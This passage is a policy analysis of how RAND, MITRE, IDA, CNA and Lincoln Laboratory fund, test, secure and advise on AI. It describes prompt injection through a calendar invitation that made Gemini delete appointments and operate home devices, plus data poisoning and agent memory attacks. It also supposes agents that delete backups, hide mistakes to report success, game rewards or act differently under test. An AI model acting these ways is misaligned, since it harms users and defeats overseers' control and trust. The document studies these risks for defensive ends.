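The critics are right that RAND influenced the order and that a donor with a strong interest in AI risk was paying for AI work at RAND at the time, but they have not shown that the donor's money bought the influence. Alstott testified on September 19, 2023, almost six weeks before the signing, so anyone could read what RAND wanted. The larger of the two gifts came in October 2023, too late to have paid for much of the drafting. Matheny had also worked on technology policy in the White House before either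 gift. Cruz was also wrong to call Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money came mainly from a Facebook fortune, although Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic would have supported a more careful version of the claim.

Knowing which budget paid the people who wrote the drafts would settle more of the dispute. Government policy allows federally funded centers to help draft policy documents, so if the work was done under contract, an agency had approved it. If gifts paid for it, a private donor was in effect subsidizing the drafting of federal policy, with no sponsoring agency accountable for the choice of adviser. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role "in detail" but did not establish who had paid.

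Cruz's second accusation in the letter has drawn less attention and concerns contract money. The Department of Homeland Security had paid RAND for research on false and misleading information, which Cruz treated as help with censorship. Critics who distrust a report can therefore call its funder suspect whether the money was a gift from a donor or came from a contract with the administration.

### How RAND pays for its AI work now

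Federal agencies still provide most of RAND's income, accounting for $334 million, or 71%, of its revenue in fiscal year 2025. Contributions and foundations provided another 19%. RAND's clients include DOD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the British technology ministry, but the revenue figures do not separate AI from other subjects.

RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show that contributions nearly tripled from $32.7 million in fiscal year 2024 to $96.7 million in 2025, while revenue from contracts and grants stayed at about $426 million. Donors restricted about $72 million of the 2025 contributions to particular purposes or later years. RAND's funding page lists only $59.2 million in contributions for 2025. The most likely reason is that the audited accounts record a firm promise in full when the donor makes it, even if the money will arrive over several years.

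Much of this growth probably supports work on AI and other extreme risks, though neither set of figures shows this directly. RAND says that researchers at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology start much of the work themselves and that donors pay for it. The center builds on the Technology and Security Policy Center, which received Open Philanthropy's $6 million. Its subjects include protecting advanced models from theft, the misuse of AI in biology, and the computing power that frontier models need. It also runs Canary, a project on evaluating AI risks, with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A military sponsor might have asked for some of this research, but the work would have had to fit under the cap on staff years.

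The parent division thanks more than a dozen philanthropic supporters, several of whom are connected. RAND lists Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures separately, although Good Ventures is Coefficient's main source of money. It also lists Tallinn, as well as Longview, Founders Pledge and Effektiv Spenden, which advise donors with similar interests or pool their money. Others, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, are not part of this group. RAND's AI researchers could probably survive the loss of any one donor, except perhaps the largest. They would have more trouble if effective altruists as a group lost interest in AI or lost their money.

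The conflict-of-interest rules for federally funded centers cover the contractor's business and its staff's private interests. They do not fit well when a donor to the parent organization holds shares in an AI company, because the donor is neither a business partner nor an employee. Yet RAND's centers may advise DOD on buying that company's products. RAND maintains that its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias whoever pays for it, and it publishes the names of its large funders so that others can look for conflicts. This disclosure is useful, but readers still have to find out for themselves what each donor owns.

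Philanthropic funding does not make RAND's AI researchers independent of the government. A donor-funded team can ordinarily publish a report critical of military AI without getting a government sponsor to approve the project. But RAND still earns about $185 million a year from defense and other national security agencies, and an official who is angered by the report but cannot cancel it can give the next contract to another organization.

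## MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, its assurance method and its policy advice

MITRE's public work on AI consists mostly of engineering tools, unlike RAND's, which is mostly written studies. The tools are a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, a procedure for checking whether a system is fit for a particular job, and a laboratory for carrying it out. MITRE also advises the government on regulating AI, and much of that advice favors the kinds of tools it builds.

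MITRE's six FFRDCs serve the Department of Defense, the Federal Aviation Administration, the Department of Homeland Security, the Treasury, the health agency that runs Medicare, and NIST. But MITRE develops its attack catalogue partly through its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which is not an FFRDC and works with member companies. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 companies for the latest round of work, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the security firm CrowdStrike and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. The companies that help write the catalogue therefore include both sellers and buyers of security products.

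### How ATLAS describes an attack

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is MITRE's free, public catalogue of attacks on AI. MITRE modeled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how hackers break into ordinary computer networks. According to MITRE (2023), the entries in ATLAS draw on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses.

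A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Mitigations are defenses against particular techniques. Each case study is a step-by-step account of a real attack or a demonstration, with a tactic and a technique listed for each step. The July 2026 data file from MITRE (2026) contains 16 tactics. Fourteen of them, such as getting into a system, stealing passwords or removing data, have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" means gaining a way to use or inspect a model, and "AI Attack Staging" means preparing an attack for a particular model, for example by practicing on a stand-in.

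The best-known early attack on a chatbot shows how the scheme works. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, which chatted with people on Twitter and learned from what they wrote. Users sent it racist and abusive messages, it began to produce similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. At the level of tactics, the attack has four stages:

- **AI Model Access:** anyone with a Twitter account could talk to the bot.
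- **Initial Access:** the users' messages entered the data from which Tay learned.
- **Persistence:** the abuse stayed in that data, so it affected later conversations with other people.
- **Impact:** the bot became unusable and embarrassed its owner.

Nobody broke into Microsoft's computers, and an ordinary security team might not have called this an attack. Coding it this way shows a defender several places to intervene. Microsoft could have limited who talked to the bot, filtered what it learned, or checked its output before posting.

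In the first case study in the ATLAS data, security researchers tested whether they could slip malicious web traffic past an AI detector. They found a published paper on a similar detector, gathered data on about 60 million web messages, and trained a stand-in model that caught around 99% of the malicious ones. The real detector classed their disguised samples as harmless with more than 80% confidence. MITRE codes this as six steps, three of which are staging. Attackers can do some of the staging on their own computers, where the victim can't notice it.

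### What the growing counts measure

ATLAS has grown quickly, but no single source shows the full growth. MITRE (2021), a release note, gives the early figures, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives those for September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security company Vectra AI, reports the next set from MITRE's change log, and the training organization EC-Council published a count in August 2026.

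| Date | Techniques, including sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 47 | None listed | 15 |
| September 2025 | 112 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 140 | 32 | 42 |
| August 2026 | 170 | 35 | 57 |

The case study count in the last row is probably already too low. The July 2026 data file numbers them from 0 to 67, so there could be up to 68.

This growth reflects both new attacks and finer sorting of old ones, so the number of techniques is a poor guide to how much the danger has increased. For example, "Cost Harvesting", or running up a victim's computing bill, has been in the catalogue since 2021. In March 2026 MITRE divided it into three sub-techniques, according to whether the attacker sends many requests that each need little computing, sends a few that need a lot, or traps an AI agent in pointless work. Only the last depends on a recent development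 in AI.

Since September 2025, MITRE has also rated each technique by the evidence behind it. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used in a real attack. Users can filter the techniques by rating on the website so that they can deal with proven threats first.

The ratings are not always reliable. In the July 2026 data, deepfake-assisted phishing (tricking people with a faked voice or video of someone they trust) is rated "feasible", the lowest level, but its entry describes extensive criminal campaigns and cites a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. A bank that filtered the catalogue for realized threats would therefore miss deepfake phishing, which is one of the most expensive.

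The case studies lean toward demonstrations too. One older study records a real crime, in which attackers fooled a foreign tax authority's face recognition system and caused losses of more than $77 million. But MITRE classes all ten of the newest as exercises, and most of the researchers behind them work for companies that sell security products. Such companies have good reason to publish alarming demonstrations, but they also have the skills to find real flaws, and in several of these cases the affected product's maker confirmed and fixed the problem.

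Four of the same ten cases involve Microsoft products, although Microsoft helps to develop ATLAS. This offers some reassurance about corporate influence, because these cases would have been obvious ones to remove if contributors could keep their own failures out.

ATT&CK draws on more evidence of real attacks than ATLAS because criminals and spies have been attacking ordinary networks for decades. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version of ATT&CK covers 182 groups of attackers and 61 campaigns. The public record of real attacks on AI systems is still thin, so ATLAS is better at showing what attackers could do than what they usually do.

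### The turn to AI agents

Much of the new material in ATLAS since late 2025 concerns AI agents, which are systems that use tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out tasks with little supervision. The September 2025 update, which MITRE developed with the security company Zenity, added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, 11 of which have "agent" in their names. They include planting false material in an agent's memory and changing its settings. The same update renamed the entry "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

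In October 2025 MITRE added a sixteenth tactic, "Lateral Movement", which covers attackers who are already inside a system and want to spread. The definition describes agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user's account. Entries from 2026 cover doctored tools that an agent may pick up from public collections. MITRE rates that technique as realized because attackers have already used one such tool to copy users' private data.

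Many attacks on agents begin with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Researchers at the security company SafeBreach put such instructions in a calendar invitation. When the victim asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events, it read the invitation and could follow the attacker's instructions. In demonstrations it deleted appointments, operated connected boilers and lights, and started a video call that showed the victim to the attacker. Because the assistant used only tools its owner had allowed, traditional security, which concentrates on keeping intruders out, would have had little to detect.

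MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly and investigates some new products as they appear. In February 2026 MITRE (2026) published a rapid investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The team mapped the agent's weaknesses to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques, the ones attackers depend on most, because blocking those should stop the most attacks. Cunningham and Dotter report that their project helped add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. The project has also begun writing software that simulates attacks on an organization's chatbot so that defenders can practice.

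There is fairly good evidence that people use MITRE's vocabulary. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends that its readers assess ATLAS, and says that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic's Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted a year of real attacks by people misusing AI, and some of the results went into Verizon's annual report on data breaches. They used ATT&CK instead of ATLAS because they were studying attacks carried out with AI rather than against it. This distinction is becoming less clear, since ATLAS now also includes deepfakes and other ways of using AI against people.

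### Sharing incidents in confidence

A company whose chatbot has leaked customer records has little wish to tell the public, so the cases that would be most useful to ATLAS are also the hardest to get. In October 2024, MITRE (2024) launched a scheme called AI Incident Sharing with more than 15 companies. Christina Liaghati of MITRE told IT Brew that the field needed more data on how AI systems are "attacked in the wild" (*MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, 2024).

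In the scheme MITRE (2024) describes, trusted contributors submit and receive anonymous reports. Each report describes the AI component that failed, the system and users affected, the attacker, and how the failure was noticed. MITRE based the format on STIX, a standard that security software already reads, so a company's tools can import reports automatically. MITRE compares the scheme with CVE, the public list of known software flaws that it runs for the government and whose funding nearly lapsed in 2025.

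Confidential incident reporting differs from CVE, which is useful because anyone can look up a flaw and check whether their own software has it. Confidentiality may persuade more companies to admit failures, but it prevents outsiders from judging how many incidents there are or which kinds are becoming more common. Contributors can learn from a competitor's accident before researchers or members of Congress can read about it in a published case study.

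### The assurance process, applied to a hospital robot

ATLAS catalogues ways someone might attack an AI system, but most failures of AI in daily use involve no attacker. MITRE's assurance process, which Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI Assurance*, covers any risk that could keep a system from doing its job, even one that would only waste people's time. They tried the process on five systems, including a policy search tool, a biometric system and an augmented-reality microscope. They describe one trial in detail, on a prototype hospital robot that measures patients' vital signs without touching them.

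The process begins with the robot's intended use. A clinician gives the robot a task, and the robot drives to the right patient in the right room, takes the measurements with a camera and enters them in the medical record. The team then looked for everything that could go wrong, including foreseeable misuse. Some of the risks it found were outside ordinary safety engineering. For example, behavior that annoys patients and clinicians or slows them down counts as a risk, because they have to accept the robot.

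People tend to think of the risks they already know, so MITRE has a checklist for this stage. *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)* merges more than 50 existing frameworks into a list of 66 needs in 11 categories. The list can remind an analyst to consider privacy or fairness, but it can't include needs that none of those frameworks cover.

Next the team estimated how severe and how likely each risk was. It dismissed many as unimportant, but two stood out. The robot might mistake one patient for another and put the readings in the wrong record, which could lead to the wrong treatment. The robot might also get lost. That would usually do less harm, mainly by delaying care, but the team expected it to happen often.

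Testing supported both concerns, so the team changed the design. It arranged the software so that the robot could mix up patients only if several unlikely failures happened independently. It also added a second positioning system, roughly an indoor version of GPS, to check the robot's estimate of its position. Because these additions could fail in new ways, the team repeated the process, this time listing 58 risks for the completed system. After tests on recorded data, in simulation, on the robot and with human participants, it concluded that the risks were adequately controlled.

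The results go into an assurance plan, which has 13 parts in MITRE's template. Some describe the system and its risks. Others specify who will monitor the system over time, how users can report problems, and which changes to the software or its surroundings require a new assessment. For the robot, the plan called for a review and automatic tests before anyone changed the software.

The trial is good evidence that the process can find problems early enough to fix them. It is weaker evidence that the finished robot was safe, because the same organization built the robot, tested it and judged the result, and the published account gives no failure rates. The team wrote the monitoring part of the plan but never carried it out, so the trial did not test whether the process catches problems that appear after months of use.

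In a real government purchase, Robbins and colleagues would divide these jobs. The office buying the system would be responsible for the plan, a separate organization would test the system, and a regulator would decide whether to allow it into use. Monitoring might need its own contract, and an agency that has budgeted only to buy the system may have no money left for it.

Other trials showed the limits of testing. In one, the designers had not captured enough expert knowledge of the task, a problem no standard metric was likely to reveal. The process also took much discussion, partly because developers, users and AI specialists used the same words differently. But an agency can stop after the first step and still have a useful list of concerns, which makes the method practical for small projects.

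The method is hardest to apply to general-purpose models. Robbins and colleagues write that the general risks of such models may already be well understood, while the risks for a particular mission are not. They are right about mission risks, since a language model that summarizes news well may still summarize medical records badly. But it is doubtful that the general risks of frontier models are well understood, because these models often surprise their developers. In the same paper, Robbins and colleagues concede that knowledge of AI risks and remedies will be "far from being exhaustive anytime soon".

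### A laboratory for assurance

MITRE carried out these trials in its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab. According to slides from August 2024 (MITRE, 2024), the lab's mission is to "proactively discover and mitigate mission-critical risks" in AI systems. MITRE hopes that labs for particular sectors will copy it and form a national network.

The lab's tools correspond to the stages of the process. A searchable knowledge base helps investigators find suitable tests and similar past cases, and MITRE planned to add anonymous reports from the ATLAS community. SIREN is a sandbox, a closed environment where teams can safely test applications that use language models. They can measure, for instance, how often a model answering questions from an agency's documents finds the right passage and how often it makes something up. Another tool records how people behave when they work with an AI system, which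 matters when the system is accurate but its users trust it too much or too little.

One of the tools uses a language model to sort companies' replies when an agency asks the market for information before a purchase, and points staff to the most promising respondents. This could save a small office weeks of reading. It could also unintentionally put a supplier at a disadvantage if the model favors a certain writing style or misses an unusual product. A tool that ranks suppliers would have to be as impartial as MITRE's own advice must be under the rules for FFRDCs.

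The slides also mention President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a March 2024 White House memo on how agencies should use it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his budget office replaced the memo that April. MITRE's *AI Assurance* page now presents the lab mainly as a way to build trust in AI for health care, defense and public services. The order accounted for part of the official demand for the engineering work, though the work itself did not depend on it.

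### MITRE's advice on regulation

MITRE published its fullest proposal, *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security*, in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, when Congress was holding its first hearings on the new language models. The paper divides AI into three groups that need different rules: AI that is part of a larger product, AI that makes a person more capable, and AI that pursues goals on its own. Its five authors included the head of MITRE's research arm and a member of MITRE's government relations team.

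MITRE wanted existing regulators to take the lead on AI inside products. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, already regulates software that works as a medical device and could extend those rules to AI. MITRE opposed a single AI agency because AI would soon be part of nearly every technology, and a new agency would duplicate the work of regulators who knew their industries better. This plan is weak on general-purpose models, which belong to no particular industry. If the same model's flaws appear in medicine, banking and aviation, each regulator may examine only the products in its own industry, leaving the model itself unexamined.

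MITRE also wanted developers to prepare an "assurance case" before deployment, a documented argument that makes a specific claim about the system, presents the evidence for it and explains how the evidence supports the claim. For a system that reads X-rays, the claim might be that it finds a certain disease with a given accuracy in adults scanned on certain machines. The developer would also have to explain how the system detects images outside those limits, such as a child's X-ray, and warns the user. Along with the test scores, the developer would have to explain why the tests are enough to support the claim.

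MITRE preferred to address harmful uses of AI by having the users punished. It called for AI systems to keep records that would let investigators establish who had used them and with what intent, and for penalties to increase with the harm done. MITRE acknowledged that punishment comes after the damage and that users can hide their identities, so it also wanted outside watchdogs to be able to monitor AI services for misuse as it happened.

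MITRE's most contested position was its opposition to regulating access to the chips that train large models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had proposed such regulation, which MITRE called "misguided". MITRE argued that new methods were reducing the need for computing power, that worldwide enforcement would be extremely difficult and might ultimately require military force, and that partial enforcement would help America's rivals.

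The argument about enforcement is serious, but the one about new methods is weaker than it looks. MITRE's example was LoRA, a technique that makes it cheaper to adapt an existing model but does little to reduce the cost of training a powerful one in the first place. MITRE noted in the same document that this cost limited such training mainly to large companies and well-funded start-ups. Having a small number of developers who make large, visible purchases of chips would make it practical to regulate computing power.

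To address the dangers of more independent AI, MITRE asked for more federal money for research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, beginning with a common vocabulary. Officials who award grants could then check AI proposals against alignment principles, much as they check research on human subjects. Risky experiments would take place under graded precautions like those in biology laboratories. But MITRE opposed any limit on research toward human-level AI, partly because it expected large benefits and partly because it thought a worldwide limit impractical.

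In July 2024 MITRE prepared a paper, *Assuring AI Security and Safety through AI Regulation*, for whoever won that November's presidential election. MITRE advised the next administration to close the gap between those who write AI policy and the agencies that carry it out, to set assurance requirements sector by sector, and to make the use of AI more transparent. MITRE (2024) wrote that regulation had begun to meet the need but that "more progress is needed". By writing before the vote, MITRE avoided tailoring its advice to one party's winner, but it wrongly assumed that the winner would want more AI regulation.

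### Has the advice changed policy?

The government has done some of what MITRE asked. There is no single federal AI agency, and regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration still handle AI in their own fields. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a center where companies and agencies could share information about AI threats, and for more research on understanding and controlling AI systems. The auditing firm BABL AI writes in *MITRE Releases AI Security and Safety Framework for Incoming Administration* that by early 2026 several agencies had reportedly reviewed draft plans for sharing threat information. It also reports that MITRE and NIST began working together in January 2026 on defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks and on advanced manufacturing.

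Other MITRE proposals were not adopted, or policy moved in the opposite direction. No federal law requires an assurance case for AI across industries. Four months after MITRE advised against using computing power to regulate AI, Biden's executive order used it to decide which companies had to report on their models, though the order did not limit how much they could use. Under Trump's 2026 order on frontier models, the government asks for access to certain models before release, whatever industry will use them. This departs from MITRE's preference for regulating AI at the point of use.

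Even where policy matched MITRE's advice, the match is little evidence of influence. Congress created no new agency, in line with MITRE's advice, but that inaction did not require any advice. The Future of Life Institute had asked for more safety research two months before MITRE did, and MITRE quoted the Institute's list. The evidence of RAND's part in the 2023 order is much stronger. MITRE may still influence regulation, since its staff work inside agencies every day and could make the same points in private, but such advice leaves no public record.

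MITRE's influence on practice is easier to see, and it doesn't require a change in law. A company that uses the ATLAS or ATT&CK categories adopts MITRE's way of dividing up the problem, which shapes what the company looks for.

MITRE may also stand to gain from its own policy advice, a problem that the conflict rules for FFRDCs barely address. In its 2023 proposal, MITRE cited ATLAS and ATT&CK as models for sharing information. It also recommended automated red teaming, gave its own Caldera software as the example, and said such capabilities would benefit from more research funding. Caldera is free, but more federal spending on assurance and red teaming would probably bring MITRE work. The recommendations may still be right, because people who build such tools know their value better than most. The advice that would not bring MITRE any business, such as leaving medical AI to the medical regulator,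 deserves more weight.

### Misbehavior without an attacker

The most basic objection to ATLAS is that it assumes an attacker. Each of its 16 tactics describes something that "the adversary" is trying to do. If a company's AI agent deletes its backups because it has misjudged what its instructions allow, or hides a mistake so that it can report success, nobody has attacked the agent, so these events have no natural place in the catalogue. Yet loss of control would look more like these events than like the manipulation of Tay. MITRE's study of OpenClaw, an agent that acts without constant oversight, has the same limitation because it examined how an attacker could exploit the agent.

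MITRE argued in its 2023 proposal that a human hacker, a hacker with AI help and an AI acting on its own would all have to break into a power station through the same weaknesses, so repairing them makes the station safer from all three. MITRE added that whether an AI might develop a harmful goal by itself "may not matter", since people were already giving AI such goals on purpose. It was referring to Chaos-GPT, an early agent whose user had told it to destroy humanity.

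This is a good argument for protecting power stations, and it does not depend on what an AI's goals are. It works less well when an AI already has access to the system. The attack in the Gemini demonstration did its damage with permissions the victim had granted, and an agent that went wrong unprompted could do the same without exploiting any weakness. MITRE also assumed that AI has no inherent purpose and gets its goals from people, through instructions or by learning from what they do and write. Even if that is true, an AI can learn something its makers did not mean to teach, which leaves no culprit to deter or punish.

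Some defenses against attackers would still help when there is no attacker. For example, an agent that cannot delete backups without a person's approval is blocked whether a hidden message or its own poor judgment led it to try. Detection methods are harder to reuse, because searching incoming email for malicious instructions finds nothing if no attacker sent any.

The rest of MITRE's work also applies when there is no attacker. The incident-sharing scheme accepts reports of accidents, and the hospital robot got lost without anyone tricking it. The assurance process could treat an agent's tendency to exceed its instructions as one more risk to estimate, test and monitor. However, its methods assume that a system that behaves well in tests will behave much the same in use. That is reasonable for a robot that gets lost in a corridor, but less so for a model that can recognize a test and behave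 differently.

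## How defense research centers test and secure military AI

Test and evaluation, the military's formal process for finding out whether a system works and is safe to field, assumes that the system will behave in use much as it did in tests. AI makes that assumption less reliable. Four institutions among the defense federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) and their operators have worked on the problem: the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), CNA (the nonprofit that runs the Center for Naval Analyses), MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They have published a good deal about how to test military AI, but much less about how particular systems performed.

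### Why passing a test proves less for AI

Testers cannot fly a new aircraft in every combination of altitude, speed and weather. They test a sample of conditions and assume the aircraft will behave similarly in between. This usually works because an aircraft's performance changes smoothly, and engineers know the main exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound.

Machine learning systems learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a tiny change in the input can produce a very different output, and failures can occur anywhere in the normal range of conditions, not only at its edges. Usually no theory predicts where the failures will occur. Standard statistical test plans therefore tend to make these systems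 look more predictable than they are.

The number of possible conditions also makes it harder to test machines that act on their own. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and teammates could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations.

A good test record may reveal little about rare failures. Suppose the Army's vehicle-spotting software completes 300 independent trials without a mistake. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of doing so (0.99^300). Testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but if it is close to 1% and soldiers use the software 10,000 times, it will fail about 100 times.

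If a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and one in a million takes about 3 million.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on the trials resembling actual use. If only six of the 300 trials took place in fog, six successes would still be compatible with a failure rate in fog of up to 39%. The trials must also be independent, and 300 nearly identical frames from one drone video are closer to a single trial than to 300.

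The arithmetic is the same for missiles and AI systems. But missile engineers can also use what they know about physics and each component, while the developers of a large learned model often can't explain why it gave a particular answer.

Trial results also apply only to the version tested. DOD expects developers to keep retraining these systems and writes that "fixed test configurations are a thing of the past". A few systems may also keep learning in the field. DOD gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. That might be sensible in a forest but useless in a desert, and a test done before the vehicle learned this behavior would not have shown the problem.

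### IDA and DOD's guide to testing AI

IDA helped DOD turn these problems into instructions for testers. It has supported DOD's developmental testing office, which covers systems still in development, since a 2009 law re-established its director's post. IDA also helps write the office's guidance, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Institute for Defense Analyses*. In June 2025, IDA researchers Jordan and Sparrow presented the AI guidebook to practitioners and asked for help with a second edition (*Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, 2025). MITRE staff had joined IDA staff for a similar webinar that April, which DOD's acquisition university (DAU) recorded as *DTE&A's Guidance and Tools For Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Systems* (2025).

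The guidebook covers how government testers can evaluate a system they can't test comprehensively. DOD describes this guidance as the test community's current consensus, so it is expert advice rather than experimental results.

Testing starts with data. A developer trains a model on one set of examples and tests it on another. A good score is weak evidence of how the model will perform in unfamiliar conditions if the two sets are too similar, but if they are too different, the model may fail without testers learning much. Testers also need to know whether either set resembles the battlefield, but DOD concedes that they generally lack a way to measure this and will have to rely on expert judgment at first.

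Testers then measure average performance and worst-case performance separately. Traditional test plans may be enough for the average. To find the worst cases, testers use the result of each test to choose the next. If the software has trouble recognizing a truck half in shadow, the next trial might deepen the shadow or turn the truck. Automated tools can run thousands of these trials, but they need a simulator realistic enough for the results to be valid.

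When nobody knows the right answer to a test question, testers can check whether the system's answers are consistent. For instance, a language program's output should not change when a tester replaces a word with a synonym. For some models, mathematicians can prove a limit on how large an error can be, which would let testers run fewer trials. Separate monitoring software can also intervene during use if the system starts to behave dangerously.

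None of this is possible unless the government can get the developer's data. Jordan and Sparrow bluntly tell buyers that "you get what you pay for". An agency has to write access to training data and development records into the contract, and may have to pay to use the contractor's intellectual property. Recording instruments inside a weapon also take up space, weight and power that its designers want for other things. These are perhaps the most useful parts of the advice, because a program office can act on them before anyone has solved the scientific problems.

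An earlier IDA paper, *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), came out of a project for a DOD research office. DOD cites it in the guidebook on testing whether operators trust AI appropriately, and the National Academies cite it in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of the Air Force's AI testing. These citations show that the paper reached officials and outside experts, but it is less clear whether it improved the testing of any weapon.

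The guidebooks explain how to carry out policy but do not bind anyone. DOD states that the autonomy volume "is not a directive". Binding policy has been slower to change. GAO concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that DOD needed to update its policies to support its plans for modernizing tests.

The AI guidebook touches on misbehavior that no attacker caused. It calls for testers to look for reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well in training in a way its designers did not intend. Jordan and Sparrow, summarizing the approvals a system may need, list "loss of control" as a concern under DOD's directive on autonomous weapons. Poor cooperation between people and machines, weak worst-case performance and security flaws could all contribute to it. Testers ask whether a commander can stop a particular weapon, which is a narrower question than the one about frontier models,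 and they can test it on a range.

IDA's other policy center, the Science and Technology Policy Institute, does research for the White House science office, so its advice goes to people who set national science policy rather than to those who test weapons.

### Agents fall between the two guidebooks

In June 2026 DOD announced Agent Network, a system of AI agents that will search intelligence and operational data and offer commanders options. DOD promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but its two guidebooks give testers limited help in keeping that promise. The autonomy volume leaves out decision aids that do not act physically. The AI volume describes testing of generative AI, which produces text and images, as "still in its infancy" and leaves most of it for a later edition. The Institute for Defense Analyses does list tailored tests for generative models among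 its services in *Enhancing the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*.

The most detailed account of the gap comes from outside government. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to identify what each assumes about the system being tested. They found eight assumptions, all of which are less reliable for AI agents.

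Testers assume that they can specify the inputs, but an AI agent chooses its own sources and tools, so it partly determines its own inputs. They also assume that evidence stays current, but an agent with a memory is a slightly different system each week even if nobody updates it. A third assumption is that repeated trials measure the same thing, but an agent works in a chain, with each result feeding the next step. If each of 20 steps had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, about 18% of runs would contain at least one error. In practice the errors are not independent, because one bad step can spoil those after it, or a later step may catch the mistake.

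Richard and colleagues locate the weakness in the argument that test results justify fielding an agent. A program can complete every required test, get accurate results, and still lack good grounds for fielding its agent.

They propose that testers make narrower claims. Testers may be able to show that an agent works for one mission within stated limits, that other software blocks certain actions, or that the agent's results vary by a known amount from run to run, though some of the methods are still immature. Approval would also expire under conditions set in advance, and someone would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. This is sensible but would be awkward for a military that wants one agent to do many jobs, because each new job would need its own evidence. The review covers only documented practices, so it could miss better methods that the military keeps secret.

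### CNA's safety plan for the Navy

CNA took up the subject earlier, from the perspective of military operations. In 2019 the Navy was developing an AI framework that the Chief of Naval Operations had ordered. Lewis (2019), in *AI Safety*, asked what the Navy should do to use AI safely. He took a risk management approach, identifying and analyzing the risks and proposing concrete actions.

CNA (2019) divides the risks of the Navy's use of AI by who could fix them. Some are technical risks that come with the technology wherever people use it, such as bias, which the Navy could tackle only with industry and universities. Others, such as autonomy, arise from particular military missions, and the Navy would have to deal with them itself through experiments, research and new operating concepts. The paper also describes institutional changes that would promote safety in the Navy's AI work.

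The division is useful because it discourages the Navy from treating safety as something a supplier delivers with the software. A supplier can improve how well its program recognizes boats, but it can't decide how certain a crew should be before firing on one. But the two kinds of risk are harder to separate in today's general-purpose models, because the supplier may not know the mission and the Navy may not know how the supplier trained the model.

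CNA argued that safety would also help the Navy fight. In its summary of the plan, CNA (2019) warned against both trusting AI too much and refusing to use it, and noted that allies would want their own safety concerns addressed before working closely with American systems. This argument is more likely to persuade an admiral than one that presents safety as a limit on what the Navy may do.

In a later memorandum, CNA tried to turn ethical principles for autonomous weapons into something officials could use. It lists more than 550 possible sources of risk, each worded as a question, in 13 groups. Buyers can turn the questions into contract requirements, and commanders can use them as a checklist before deploying a system. The list is more useful to a buyer with months to prepare than to a commander with an hour, who would need to know which few questions matter most.

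It is hard to trace what became of the 2019 plan, partly because DOD did not then track whether anyone acted on its study centers' recommendations. The Navy's tone has changed since then. Its July 2026 plan, the Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence, contains more than a dozen instructions for integrating and deploying data and algorithms, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). CNA still offers to help agencies evaluate their AI, as well as plan and adopt it, as described in its *Decision-Making Support to Government Leaders in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

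CNA's analysts also study military AI in Russia and China, mostly from public sources. Outside specialists can check that work more easily than tests of American weapons.

### Lincoln Laboratory's research on robust and explainable AI

Lincoln Laboratory builds and studies technology, so it works more on models than on rules for testing them. Two of its research subjects, robustness and explainability, bear directly on the problem of hidden failures. A robust model keeps giving the right answer when its input changes slightly, and an explainable model lets people see what led to its answer.

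To test a model's robustness, researchers can take a picture it labels correctly and make small changes, keeping those that lower the model's confidence, until it gets the label wrong. The less they have to change, the more fragile the model is. DOD's AI guidebook cites Soklaski and colleagues at Lincoln Laboratory on tools that automate this search. A model that withstands tiny pixel changes may still fail when mud covers half a truck, so researchers still need outdoor trials.

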